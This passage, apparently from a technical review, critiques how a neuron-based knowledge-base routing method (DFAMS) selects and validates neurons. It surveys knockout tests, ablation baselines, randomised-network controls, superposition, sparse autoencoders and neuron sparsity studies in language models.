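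The case against a common core is weaker. In 20 runs of the search, 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Random circuits of the same size would almost certainly have no connections in common, and the 11 connections alone were right over 90% of the time. Three of them, which lead from the input through the first feed-forward layer and one attention head to the output, reached 86.7%. Removing these three from the circuits already found lowered the circuits' average accuracy to 52%, about chance. When Chen and colleagues barred the search from using the three connections, it found no circuit more than 80% accurate. The search succeeded without them only when it treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks.

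It is also unclear whether the full model uses both circuits. With the first circuit removed, the remaining network still contains 93% of the second, but the network's accuracy is only 46%. Either the connections the two circuits share are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is inactive. The search also favors circuits whose removal ruins performance, so the low accuracy is partly a result of the training.

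Other search methods give unstable results too. One removes connections one at a time. Changing only the order in which it considered the attention heads produced circuits that averaged 353 connections but shared only 174. Another method found more similar circuits when they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every word instead of just choosing the right name. The lowest overlap between any two circuits rose from 6% to 34%. Part of the variation therefore comes from requiring circuits to reproduce very little of the model's behavior.

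These experiments don't use single neurons or queries with different intents, but there is no obvious reason why intent would be simpler than picking the right name. A choice between four knowledge bases is also an easy test to pass, because many combinations of neurons could put PubMed ahead. If someone finds a path for intent, it would be safer to call it "a path" rather than "the path", and to report how much of the shift from the student's answer to the doctor's remains when that path is blocked. A second search with a penalty for reusing the same connections would show how easily another path could take its place.

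## Testing whether highly scored neurons matter to the model

Checking attribution scores by removing neurons takes far less work than computing the scores that way, because the check removes one set of 2,000 neurons together instead of removing half a million neurons one at a time.

### A knockout test for the selected neurons

Suppose we want to know whether Qwen2.5-7B uses the neurons that DFAMS selects in layers 26 and 27 when it chooses a knowledge base. We put new queries into the scoring prompt, let the model answer by itself, and record the log-probability of the right name. Then we repeat the run with different neurons switched off:

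- the 2,000 selected neurons;
- 2,000 random neurons from the rest of the same two layers, with 1,000 in each;
- the 2,000 neurons in those layers whose scores are closest to zero.

If the scores are right, removing the selected neurons should reduce the model's performance the most, and removing those with near-zero scores should barely reduce it. The neurons with the most negative scores would make a good fourth set, because the model should perform better without them.

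The random set is there because removing any 2,000 neurons may do some damage. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* handles this by drawing a control set of the same size and type from outside the circuit and calculating

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the control set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}.$$

If the model is right on 60% of queries when intact, 54% without the random neurons and 30% without the selected ones, the necessity is (54 − 30) / 60 = 0.4.

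The random control would be fairer if its neurons matched the top-scored ones in how much they usually add to the residual stream, as well as in number. A score that multiplies the gradient by the activation favours very active neurons, so removing the top-scored set disturbs the stream more than removing a typical random set of the same size.

Accuracy may be too coarse a measure. Models of this size are bad at choosing a knowledge base when asked, so their accuracy may already be too low to drop much. The log-probability of the correct answer can still drop on a query the model already gets wrong.

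The test should also include an unrelated task with a similar answer format, because neurons that help with every task would pass a test on routing alone. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the average damage from removing the circuits of five other tasks. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole feed-forward layers selected with integrated gradients, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points. Circuits made up of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, which is encouraging for a method that selects neurons.

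None of this would take long. The routing step in DFAMS takes 0.13 seconds per query. If each knockout run took as long, testing 25 sets of neurons on 500 queries each would take about half an hour.

### Zeros, averages and borrowed values

Switching a neuron off means putting some other number in place of its activation, and the choice of number can decide the result. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the usual choices on a single scale. They start with two prompts that differ only in the detail that determines the answer. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on its partner, then replacing $a$ with $v$ gives a dose of

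$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's value unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two prompts, where it pushes the model toward neither answer. A dose of −1 sets it to its value on the partner prompt.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on a PubMed query, 2 on a matching StatPearls query, and 3.5 on average over all queries:

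| Replacement | Value | Dose on the PubMed query | Dose on the StatPearls query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| Average | 3.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Copied from the PubMed query | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Copied from the StatPearls query | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Setting the neuron to zero puts it far outside its normal range of 2 to 4. On the PubMed query, this pushes the model toward StatPearls three times as strongly as a real StatPearls value would. On the StatPearls query, it exaggerates the correct signal, so the model may do better with the neuron "removed". Neither result shows what the neuron does in normal use. Replacing the value with the neuron's average keeps it within the range, but removes only half of the signal on the PubMed query. A value copied from a random query could leave the neuron unchanged or reverse its signal, depending on the query.

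A neuron's average activation also depends on the token position. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses a separate average for each position, calculated on prompts that aren't part of the test. This would suit the DFAMS prompt, where the text before and after the query is fixed. But setting all 2,000 neurons to their averages still creates a combination that the model would never produce. Copying all 2,000 values from a single partner prompt avoids this problem within the set, although the copied values may not fit with the activations in the rest of the model. Copying seems the best choice when matched pairs are available.

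### Readable but unused

Yang and colleagues don't run a knockout test in either version of their paper. Their "ablation study" removes parts of the routing system, such as the threshold for skipping retrieval, or changes which neurons the small network takes as input. The language model runs unchanged every time, and Align-MLP makes the choice, so the model's own answer isn't used. The comparison with random neurons therefore measures how easily a trained network can predict the label from the neurons. They check their layer scores in the same way, by comparing them with the routing accuracy of each layer's activations.

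Kwon's probes showed that an observer can read a label that the model doesn't use. An extreme case would be a neuron that is active only on PubMed queries but has an output row of zeros. A probe could identify PubMed queries perfectly from this neuron, but removing it wouldn't change the model's output.

In DFAMS too, the model may carry information that it doesn't use to route queries. Align-MLP routes queries well from the model's neurons, even though the model itself routes them badly when asked. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because Align-MLP learns from thousands of labelled queries what each cluster contains, while the model sees only the clusters' names.

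DFAMS can route queries as long as intent can be read from the selected neurons. The missing test matters for the further claim that these neurons take part in recognising intent.

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

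*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results about neural networks. Image researchers found in 2018 that some attribution maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that matter to a model, still look plausible after someone replaces the model's weights with random numbers. Probes can also work on random networks. In the paper's own demonstration, a probe predicted whether a film review was positive with better than chance accuracy from a BERT model that had never been trained. (BERT is an older language model that fills in missing words.)

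The untrained BERT has learned nothing about reviews, but its layers don't erase the differences between words. A review containing "awful" still produces different numbers from one containing "wonderful", and the probe learns which numbers go with which label.

The paper therefore compares a result with the same analysis on $B$ randomised networks. If $k$ of them do at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

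$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The paper applies this test with 100 random networks. On film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random versions. On identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random versions. The test measures what a trained model adds to the information already present in the words, so a layer that fails it may still contain the information.

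The third experiment used a small model, Pythia-160m, to predict the locations of places from their names. The random versions of the model kept the trained token vectors and randomised only the layers. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and they still explained about 38% after passing through random layers. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than that.

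This result raises a concern about DFAMS, which also averages over tokens before predicting a label. If we randomised all of Qwen2.5-7B's layers but kept its token vectors, the word "album" would still affect the average, and Align-MLP could probably learn to send queries containing that word to the music cluster. Nobody has measured how well this would work, so it's unclear how much of the 81% accuracy with random neurons comes from the model's training.

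Even a random network can pass a careless knockout test, because its output also depends on its neurons, and gradients can correctly predict which of them most affect the loss on a given query. Removing those neurons would raise the loss more than removing random ones, although no neuron in the network recognises anything. To rule this out, the test needs new queries and a model that performs better than chance before any neurons are removed.

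### The dispute over knowledge neurons

The best-known use of integrated gradients to find neurons with a specific function is a 2022 study by Dai and colleagues, who reported that BERT has "knowledge neurons" that store facts such as the capital of a country. They scored neurons on several phrasings of each fact and kept those that repeatedly scored highly. Suppressing these neurons made the right word less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

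*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) reports the opposite result for GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model. For each of 20 factual prompts, Balogh scored the 3,072 neurons in the last layer with integrated gradients and set the 20 highest-scoring ones to zero. The probability of the right answer rose by 8.0 percentage points on average. It rose by 0.3 to 24.3 points on 17 prompts, barely changed on two, and fell by 2.1 points on one.

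According to Balogh, these neurons push the model towards common words such as "the" and "in", whatever the prompt is about. Earlier layers have already supplied the fact, mainly through attention, and the push partly obscures it. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 neurons were among 27 that Balogh had identified as having general functions, compared with 0.18 for random lists. Eight of the 27 were in the top 20 on at least 16 of the 20 prompts. A neuron that stored the capital of France shouldn't also score highly on a question about the chemical symbol for gold.

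In a smaller experiment, Balogh copied the top 20 activations from a prompt about one country to a prompt about another. In five attempts, the first country's capital never became noticeably more likely.

The rise in probability is odd, because integrated gradients give a negative score to a neuron that lowers the probability of the right answer, and such a neuron shouldn't be near the top of the list. Balogh doesn't say whether the ranking uses signed scores or absolute values, but describes the selected neurons as having "high causal influence", which suggests absolute values. If so, the signs may have predicted the result correctly, and the mistake was treating a large effect as evidence of storage. If the ranking used signed scores, the method failed more badly, because it predicted the wrong direction.

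Using zero as the replacement value probably contributed too. These neurons push in much the same direction on nearly every prompt, and setting them to zero removes that constant push. Replacing them with their average values would keep most of it, so I would expect a smaller rise.

 

The experiment also covers only one layer of one small model, and Balogh cites earlier work in which the middle layers do promote the right answer. Balogh doesn't report knocking out 20 random neurons as a matched control, so we don't know how much of the rise is specific to the top-scored ones. Balogh acknowledges that the experiment doesn't settle whether the neurons in BERT store facts, because BERT uses the words on both sides of a gap and GPT-2 uses only those before it.

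The result does not hold everywhere, either. *GKnow* (2026), a study of gender bias and factual gender, applies integrated gradients to a Llama and an Olmo model and sets the 10 or 50 highest-scoring neurons to zero. The probability of the expected answers fell on two of its test sets, as the scores would predict.

DFAMS keeps the neurons with the highest signed scores, so it should mostly avoid neurons that oppose the right answer, unless the minus signs in its formula distort the ranking. The greater risk is that its averaged scores favour general-purpose neurons like the ones Balogh found.

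### Neurons that can replace each other

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of redundancy like the saturated pair from earlier. An input is either 0 or 1, two neurons both copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one neuron is 1. When the input is 1, removing either neuron alone doesn't change the output, although each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

Real models may contain such duplicates. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025) mentions a report of "degenerate knowledge neurons", different sets of neurons that encode the same fact.

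Removing 2,000 neurons together solves the problem only if both duplicates are on the list. If B is left off because it narrowly misses the cutoff or because saturation makes its gradient small, the model will still work without A, and A will seem unused. A large effect is therefore good evidence that the model uses the selected neurons, but the lack of an effect is hard to interpret.

One response is to keep the selected neurons and remove the others. In the example, however, either A or B alone is enough to produce the right output, so this test also runs into the problem of multiple circuits. Swapping values gives a clearer answer. When the input is 0, setting either neuron to 1 turns the output on even though the other stays at 0, so both must be part of the explanation. For DFAMS, this means copying activations in both directions between PubMed and StatPearls queries, since a redundant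 neuron may show an effect in only one direction.

Redundancy is also behind the objection that *A Cooperation Index for Model Pruning*, a NeurIPS workshop paper from 2025, raises against using Shapley values for deletion. Take three neurons with activations of 1 and the output

$$F = \min(1,\ a_1 + a_2) + 0.4\, a_3.$$

The Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. Someone who shrinks the network by deleting the neuron with the lowest value will delete the third, which lowers the output from 1.4 to 1, whereas deleting the first would have left the output at 1.4. The paper's alternative, the speed at which a contribution shrinks, would distinguish these two neurons, because the first adds 1 by itself and nothing once the second is on, while the third always adds 0.4.

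A defender of Shapley values can reply that they follow from the axioms. The first two neurons produce 1 between them and are interchangeable, so efficiency requires their values to add up to 1 and symmetry requires them to be equal, which gives each neuron 1/2. Dividing the credit for a result is a different problem from finding the neuron that the network can most easily do without. Recalculating the values after each deletion helps only partly. Once the first neuron is gone, the second has a value of 1 and would be kept, but someone following the rule would already have deleted the third.

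### Counterweights

Sometimes the model's answer survives a knockout because other neurons respond to the change, which researchers call self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues think much of self-repair has a simpler cause than the usual explanation, in which a backup switches on when the main part fails.

They asked four models whether statements were true or false, using pairs that differed in one attribute. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they found two neurons, in layers 22 and 24, with a large effect. They measured how far the right answer's logit exceeded the wrong answer's, summed over the true and false statements in each pair. Replacing both neurons' values with those from the other statement in the pair reduced this lead from 18.76 to 8.46.

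Ahmad and colleagues describe this as 55% of the total effect. That figure is on the high side, because the swap also makes the two neurons push the model towards the wrong answer. Swapping every part of the model would turn the lead of 18.76 into −18.76, and the two neurons account for about 27% of that change. This is still a remarkably large share for two neurons out of half a million, and it shows what a clear positive result looks like in a model from the family that DFAMS uses.

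Many later neurons work against the right answer even when nothing has been removed, and they do so more strongly when the signal from the main neurons is stronger. Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights. One counterweight, in layer 27 of the Qwen model, lowers the lead by 5.7 when the model is intact. As the researchers push the two main neurons further from their normal values, it ends up raising the lead by 8.7.

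Ahmad and colleagues found that each contribution changed with dose in a roughly straight line, whereas the contribution of a backup that switched on at some point would stay flat and then rise. They fitted each line to three doses between 1 and −1, then used it to predict the contribution at two doses in between. The typical error was about 9% of the range over which the contribution varied. They tested 81 later neurons and similar directions, of which 52 were counterweights, 16 reinforced the main signal, and 13 had no clear relationship to it. They chose these 81 for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not apply to other neurons.

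This is a fairly good sign for gradient scores. Suppose a neuron adds 10 to the lead directly, and a counterweight takes away 3 in response. Removing the neuron lowers the lead by 7. The gradient also predicts 7, because the counterweight responds in the same proportion to tiny changes as to large ones. The gradient would miss only a silent backup, like the one in the earlier example of compensation. But the straight lines hold only within the range of normal activations, and setting a neuron to zero can go well outside that range.

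### How stable the rankings are

A list of important neurons is more convincing if a different set of queries would produce a similar list. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures this on five models and six tasks, with 1,000 prompts per task. For each prompt, it selects the 10% of neurons with the highest scores, then calculates the share of them that were also selected on at least half of the task's other prompts. The median share was 3.9% with integrated gradients and 4.5% with RelP. For attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, the medians were 88.6% and 78.4%.

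So most of the neurons that score highly on one prompt don't score highly on most others from the same task. Few neurons recur, but still far more than chance would produce, since random lists of this length would have no neurons in common on half of the prompts. The recurring neurons also matter to the model, as removing them gave a necessity of about 51 percentage points. In models of this size, a typical recurring set would contain roughly one to three thousand neurons, similar to the number that DFAMS reads. A fixed list of that length can therefore capture something real about a task while missing most of what matters for any single query.

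The scoring method also affects which neurons recur. The recurring neurons found by integrated gradients and by RelP had an overlap of 0.16, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Two lists of 100 neurons that share 28 would have about the same overlap.

High stability can also mislead. The neurons in Balogh's experiment appeared for nearly every fact, which was a sign that they had little to do with any particular fact. For intent, the useful comparison is between labels. Two sets of PubMed queries should produce more similar lists of highly scored neurons than a set of PubMed queries and a set of StatPearls queries.

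Yang and colleagues report no measurements of this kind. Several controls would show how far their selection depends on the model, the labels and luck:

- Random weights. Keep Qwen's token vectors, randomise its layers, and run the whole method again. The accuracy that remains comes from the words and the training of Align-MLP.
- Shuffled labels. Mix up the labels in the probing set, select neurons with the resulting scores, and then train Align-MLP on the correct labels. If accuracy stays the same, the scores are finding neurons that influence any answer, not neurons that help to identify the right source.
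- Random directions. Replace the selected neurons with 2,000 random weighted sums of the same averaged vectors, which would show whether individual neurons are better to read than arbitrary mixtures.
- New probing sets. Run the split-half comparison suggested earlier within each knowledge base, and compare the lists between knowledge bases too.
- Repeated seeds. Draw 20 random sets of neurons from layers 26 and 27, and train Align-MLP on each. Training takes about a minute per epoch and the Wiki data needs 13 epochs, so this would take a little over four hours. If none of the 20 sets reached 85.03%, the p-value would be just under 0.05. Training on the selected neurons with several seeds would then show whether their lead of 3.54 points is larger than the usual variation between runs.

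## Whether a single neuron is a meaningful unit

A neuron could pass all of these checks on medical queries and also respond strongly to train timetables. It would be a mistake to call it a neuron for medical research, but nobody would notice the mistake if the test queries included no timetables. Worries like this led many researchers to give up on interpreting single neurons, but several groups reopened the question in late 2026.

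### Neurons with unrelated jobs

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to distinct concepts. The best-known example, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives a causal definition, which requires that the neuron has large activations on inputs for two distinct concepts and that changing those activations affects the model's behaviour in connection with both.

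The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across several of them. Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug safety | 1 | 0 |
| Album releases | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Court rulings | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can detect a concept by multiplying the two activations by that concept's row and adding the results. On a drug query, this gives 1 for drug safety and −0.5 for each of the others, and a nonlinearity can turn the negative values into zero. If a query concerns both drugs and albums, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and each concept scores only 0.5. The scheme therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together. Interference shrinks as the number of neurons grows. Two random patterns over the 18,944 neurons in a layer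 of Qwen2.5-7B typically overlap by less than 1%.

Under superposition, one neuron's activation is ambiguous. Neuron 1 has the same value for albums and court rulings, so an observer can't determine from it which of them the query concerns. An intent could also be spread across so many neurons that none scores highly for it. If 1,000 neurons share the credit equally, each gets 0.1%, and a general-purpose neuron with 1% ranks above all of them.

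Align-MLP can learn to separate such mixtures, so superposition is less of a problem for routing in DFAMS than for the claim that the selected neurons themselves recognise intents.

However, mixed responses don't prove that a model uses superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other possible causes. In one, the concepts are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. For example, one neuron's activation could be the sum of two concepts' strengths and another's could be the difference. Both neurons would then respond to both concepts, although two neurons are enough to represent two concepts without superposition.

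### Features learned by a second network

Many researchers responded by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to untangle the first. In a common version, it converts a vector of activations $x$ into a longer list of feature strengths $f$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from the list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

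ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the loss penalises bad reconstructions, and the second penalises using too many features. In the example above, a dictionary of three features could recover drug safety, albums and court rulings as separate units.

The features are only as good as the second network. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* points out that this network is trained to reconstruct activations, not to capture what the model computes from them. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much a model's text prediction worsens when one of the best autoencoders of the time is inserted into its residual stream. The model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Newer autoencoders may reduce performance less.

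Learned features can have the same faults as neurons. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports hidden polysemanticity and redundancy in them, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations of random networks.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) questions whether any direction has a fixed meaning. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Two other vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated one. Hewitt trained the vectors to do this, so the results show that it's possible, not that it's common. The same question applies to neurons, since each one adds a fixed vector at varying strengths.

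### The case for neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the early evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts instead of combining unrelated ones, so one neuron might respond to many kinds of car.

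Cammarata also retracts an example that helped introduce the idea. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into dog neurons, as if stored there for later use. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination.

On this view, most apparent polysemanticity comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first responds to one pattern and then to related ones as training continues. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". A neuron has two poles, its positive and negative activations. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% aren't yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

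The estimate is informal. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. It's also easier to find a link between "iy" and "do it yourself" after seeing both than to predict the second from the first. The offshoots matter for intent even if they have a good explanation, because a neuron that responds both to people who want to build something themselves and to the letters "iy" would be an unreliable sign of what a user wants. Counting poles also allows a neuron to have two jobs, one for each sign.

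The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues has firmer measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

To find out how many functions a neuron has, the researchers traced which earlier neurons activate it and how its output affects later ones, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. This approach defines a neuron's function mainly by what it does in the network, and only secondarily by how similar the texts that activate it are. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

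They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions on a judge model. The judge could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with simulated ones reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating it. The first test is fairly easy, because a passage that activates a neuron may differ from random text in many ways. To recognise an intent, the neuron would have to distinguish between similar questions, such as a pharmacology student's and a doctor's.

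testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks what texts these results rest on and suggests harder cases, including system prompts, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The last of these is probably the most relevant to intent, which often depends on an earlier message.

### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026) make a different argument in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Their study, part of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, examines both the texts that activate a neuron and the vector it adds to the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, a neuron in layer 28 is active in prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both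 cases.

They translate the vectors into words with the J-lens. As Elie describes in *J-space, open models*, the method nudges the residual stream at one layer, records how the final layer changes, and averages that change over many positions and prompts. The result is a matrix $J_\ell$ for layer $\ell$. If $w$ is a neuron's output vector and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores, then $W_U J_\ell w$ estimates which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely.

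With this approach, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

The 1% figure depends partly on the lens. *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2* reports that the J lens was worse than the older logit lens at identifying the right answer in all 11 layers tested. However, the replication built the lens's matrices from at most 150 text sequences, compared with about 1,000 in the original work, and GPT-2 is an old, small model.

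Despite this result, the older objection still applies to intent recognition, which is about what the user asked. By the survey's definition, the "John" neuron is polysemantic if the relevant concepts are the tool and the Gospel, but not if the concept is the name. Treating it as a "John" neuron therefore works for predicting what the model is about to write, but not for identifying what the user asked, because its activation doesn't distinguish hacking from scripture.

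Tigges and colleagues find that a neuron's behaviour is clearest at the extremes of its output. DFAMS uses averages, in which a strong response at one token can almost disappear. Suppose a neuron's up value is 8 at one token and 0.2 at the other 99. The average is 0.28, and without the strong response it would be 0.2. Recording each neuron's largest and smallest output would preserve much more of the difference.

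Leaving out the gate may also add noise. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. One reason is that the stream needs compression more. Qwen2.5-7B has 148 neurons for every entry in its residual stream. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. If this is right, an up value is read from a vector that holds many concepts in superposition, so it can pick up traces of unrelated ones. The gate could suppress some of these false readings.

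In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) start from the opposite view, that neurons are polysemantic, but they agree that the residual stream is a bottleneck. Even a perfect set of features would have to communicate through this narrow stream, so some connections between features would be useless or harmful.

### How many neurons each token needs

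Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. On 28 November, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the test to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The group allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. These are the results for the dense models, which don't use experts:

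| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

As Gemma 3 models get larger, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number needed still rises about twentyfold. Larger models are therefore "cleaner" only if one counts the share of neurons needed rather than the number.

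The 7.8% in the Goodfire paper also leaves out a shared expert that runs on every token. When that expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. If all the neurons are ranked together in a single list, 12% are enough to stay within the same limit. This suggests that some neurons are on these lists because of the ranking rule, so the numbers in the table may be higher than necessary.

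Expert neurons may look selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the tokens with k-means instead of the router and found the neurons almost as selective. The group hasn't run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

These counts are compatible with the claim that most neurons have one job, since a model could use 286,000 neurons with clear jobs. But they make a complete explanation of a single token impractical to read. Explaining a choice between two sources requires only the neurons that differ between them, which may be few. Ahmad and colleagues traced about a quarter of a true-or-false decision to two neurons.

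### Finding harmful text with chosen neurons

A more practical test is whether someone can pick neurons by their apparent meaning and use them to recognise what a text is about. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried this with harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons without labelled examples or training, based on the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and J-lens readings of their outputs.

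The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So the descriptions capture something beyond vocabulary, which is encouraging for a neuron-based account of intent.

In separate work, Llorente-Saguer (2026) used 100 labelled examples per class to fit a direction in the residual stream that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Across 12 small models, the average AUROC was 0.982, meaning that a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one about 98% of the time. With a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless requests, the method detected 79.7% of harmful ones. If one request in a hundred were harmful, 10,000 requests would produce about 80 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

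The direction worked almost equally well in "abliterated" versions of the models, whose tendency to refuse has been removed, with the AUROC changing by no more than 0.003. A model can therefore carry information about a harmful intent whether or not it refuses the request, much as in Kwon's experiment on recognition and critique.

The harmful-text test suggests an easy-to-run baseline for DFAMS. An agent could choose 2,000 neurons whose descriptions mention clinical studies, textbooks or music, and Align-MLP could be trained on those neurons. If they routed queries as well as the neurons with the highest Shapley scores, gradients would be unnecessary for routing.

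### How the unit changes the credit

Changing the players can change the Shapley values even when the model stays the same. To see what polysemanticity does to neuron scores, take two concepts, formal wording $f_1$ and a wish for clinical evidence $f_2$. Suppose one neuron has the activation $a_1 = f_1 + f_2$ and the other has $a_2 = f_1 - f_2$. The output depends only on the wish for evidence:

$$F = f_2 = \frac{a_1 - a_2}{2}.$$

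The output is linear, so gradient times activation gives the exact Shapley values when the replacement is zero:

| Query | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Credit to neuron 1 | Credit to neuron 2 | Credit to $f_1$ | Credit to $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual wording | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Formal wording | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 2 |

Both queries produce an output of 2. But neuron 1 gets more credit under the formal wording and neuron 2 looks harmful, although formality has no effect on the output. The feature scores stay the same. If neurons mix concepts in this way, their scores on a probing set depend partly on things other than intent. Averaging over queries with varied wording would reduce the differences between individual queries, but it wouldn't separate the concepts.

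*Do we need sparsity afterall*, a small exploratory project on Gemma-2-2B, offers some support for using varied prompts. Neurons with high activation-times-gradient scores looked polysemantic on one prompt, but their roles became clearer when the researcher compared several prompts.

When neurons interact only in pairs, treating several of them as one player always gives the group the sum of their individual Shapley values and leaves the other neurons' values unchanged. In the earlier example with A, B and C, grouping B and C gives the pair 0.4 and leaves A at 0.2. DFAMS uses a second-order approximation, which includes only pairwise interactions, so it can add up the scores in a group of 20 neurons, provided the scores themselves are correct.

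Adding neurons' Shapley values to get a group's value fails when three or more neurons have to act together. Suppose the output is 1 only if one particular neuron and all 20 members of a group are on. If every neuron is a separate player, each gets 1/21, and the group's total is 20/21. If the group counts as one player, its value falls to 1/2 and the single neuron's rises from 1/21 to 1/2. Both results are correct, because treating the group as one player defines a different game.

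Learned features let researchers vary the number of players even more freely. Two features that can each produce the full output get a Shapley value of 0.5 each, like the saturated pair of neurons. If the dictionary also contains a redundant copy of one of them, each of the three features gets 1/3, so the duplicated concept gets 2/3 in total and the other gets 1/3. Changing how the autoencoder is trained can therefore change how important a concept appears.

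The Shapley calculation must also account for the autoencoder's errors. Suppose the model gives PubMed a probability of 0.8, which falls to 0.6 when the reconstruction replaces the real activations and to 0.2 when every feature is off. The features then share a gain of 0.4, while the real gain is 0.6. The missing 0.2 comes from what the dictionary failed to capture. Neurons avoid this problem because they are parts of the model itself. Arora and colleagues found that neurons can also give circuits as sparse as those built from learned features.

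It may be better to let the model's behaviour determine the groups. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* looks for recurring communities of neurons without specifying their function in advance, then tests whether each one is necessary and sufficient for a prediction. In one case, keeping only six neurons and four "always on" neurons from the feed-forward parts of six layers largely preserved the prediction. The median KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities moved, was 0.053 (zero means no change). But many prompts could not be explained this way.

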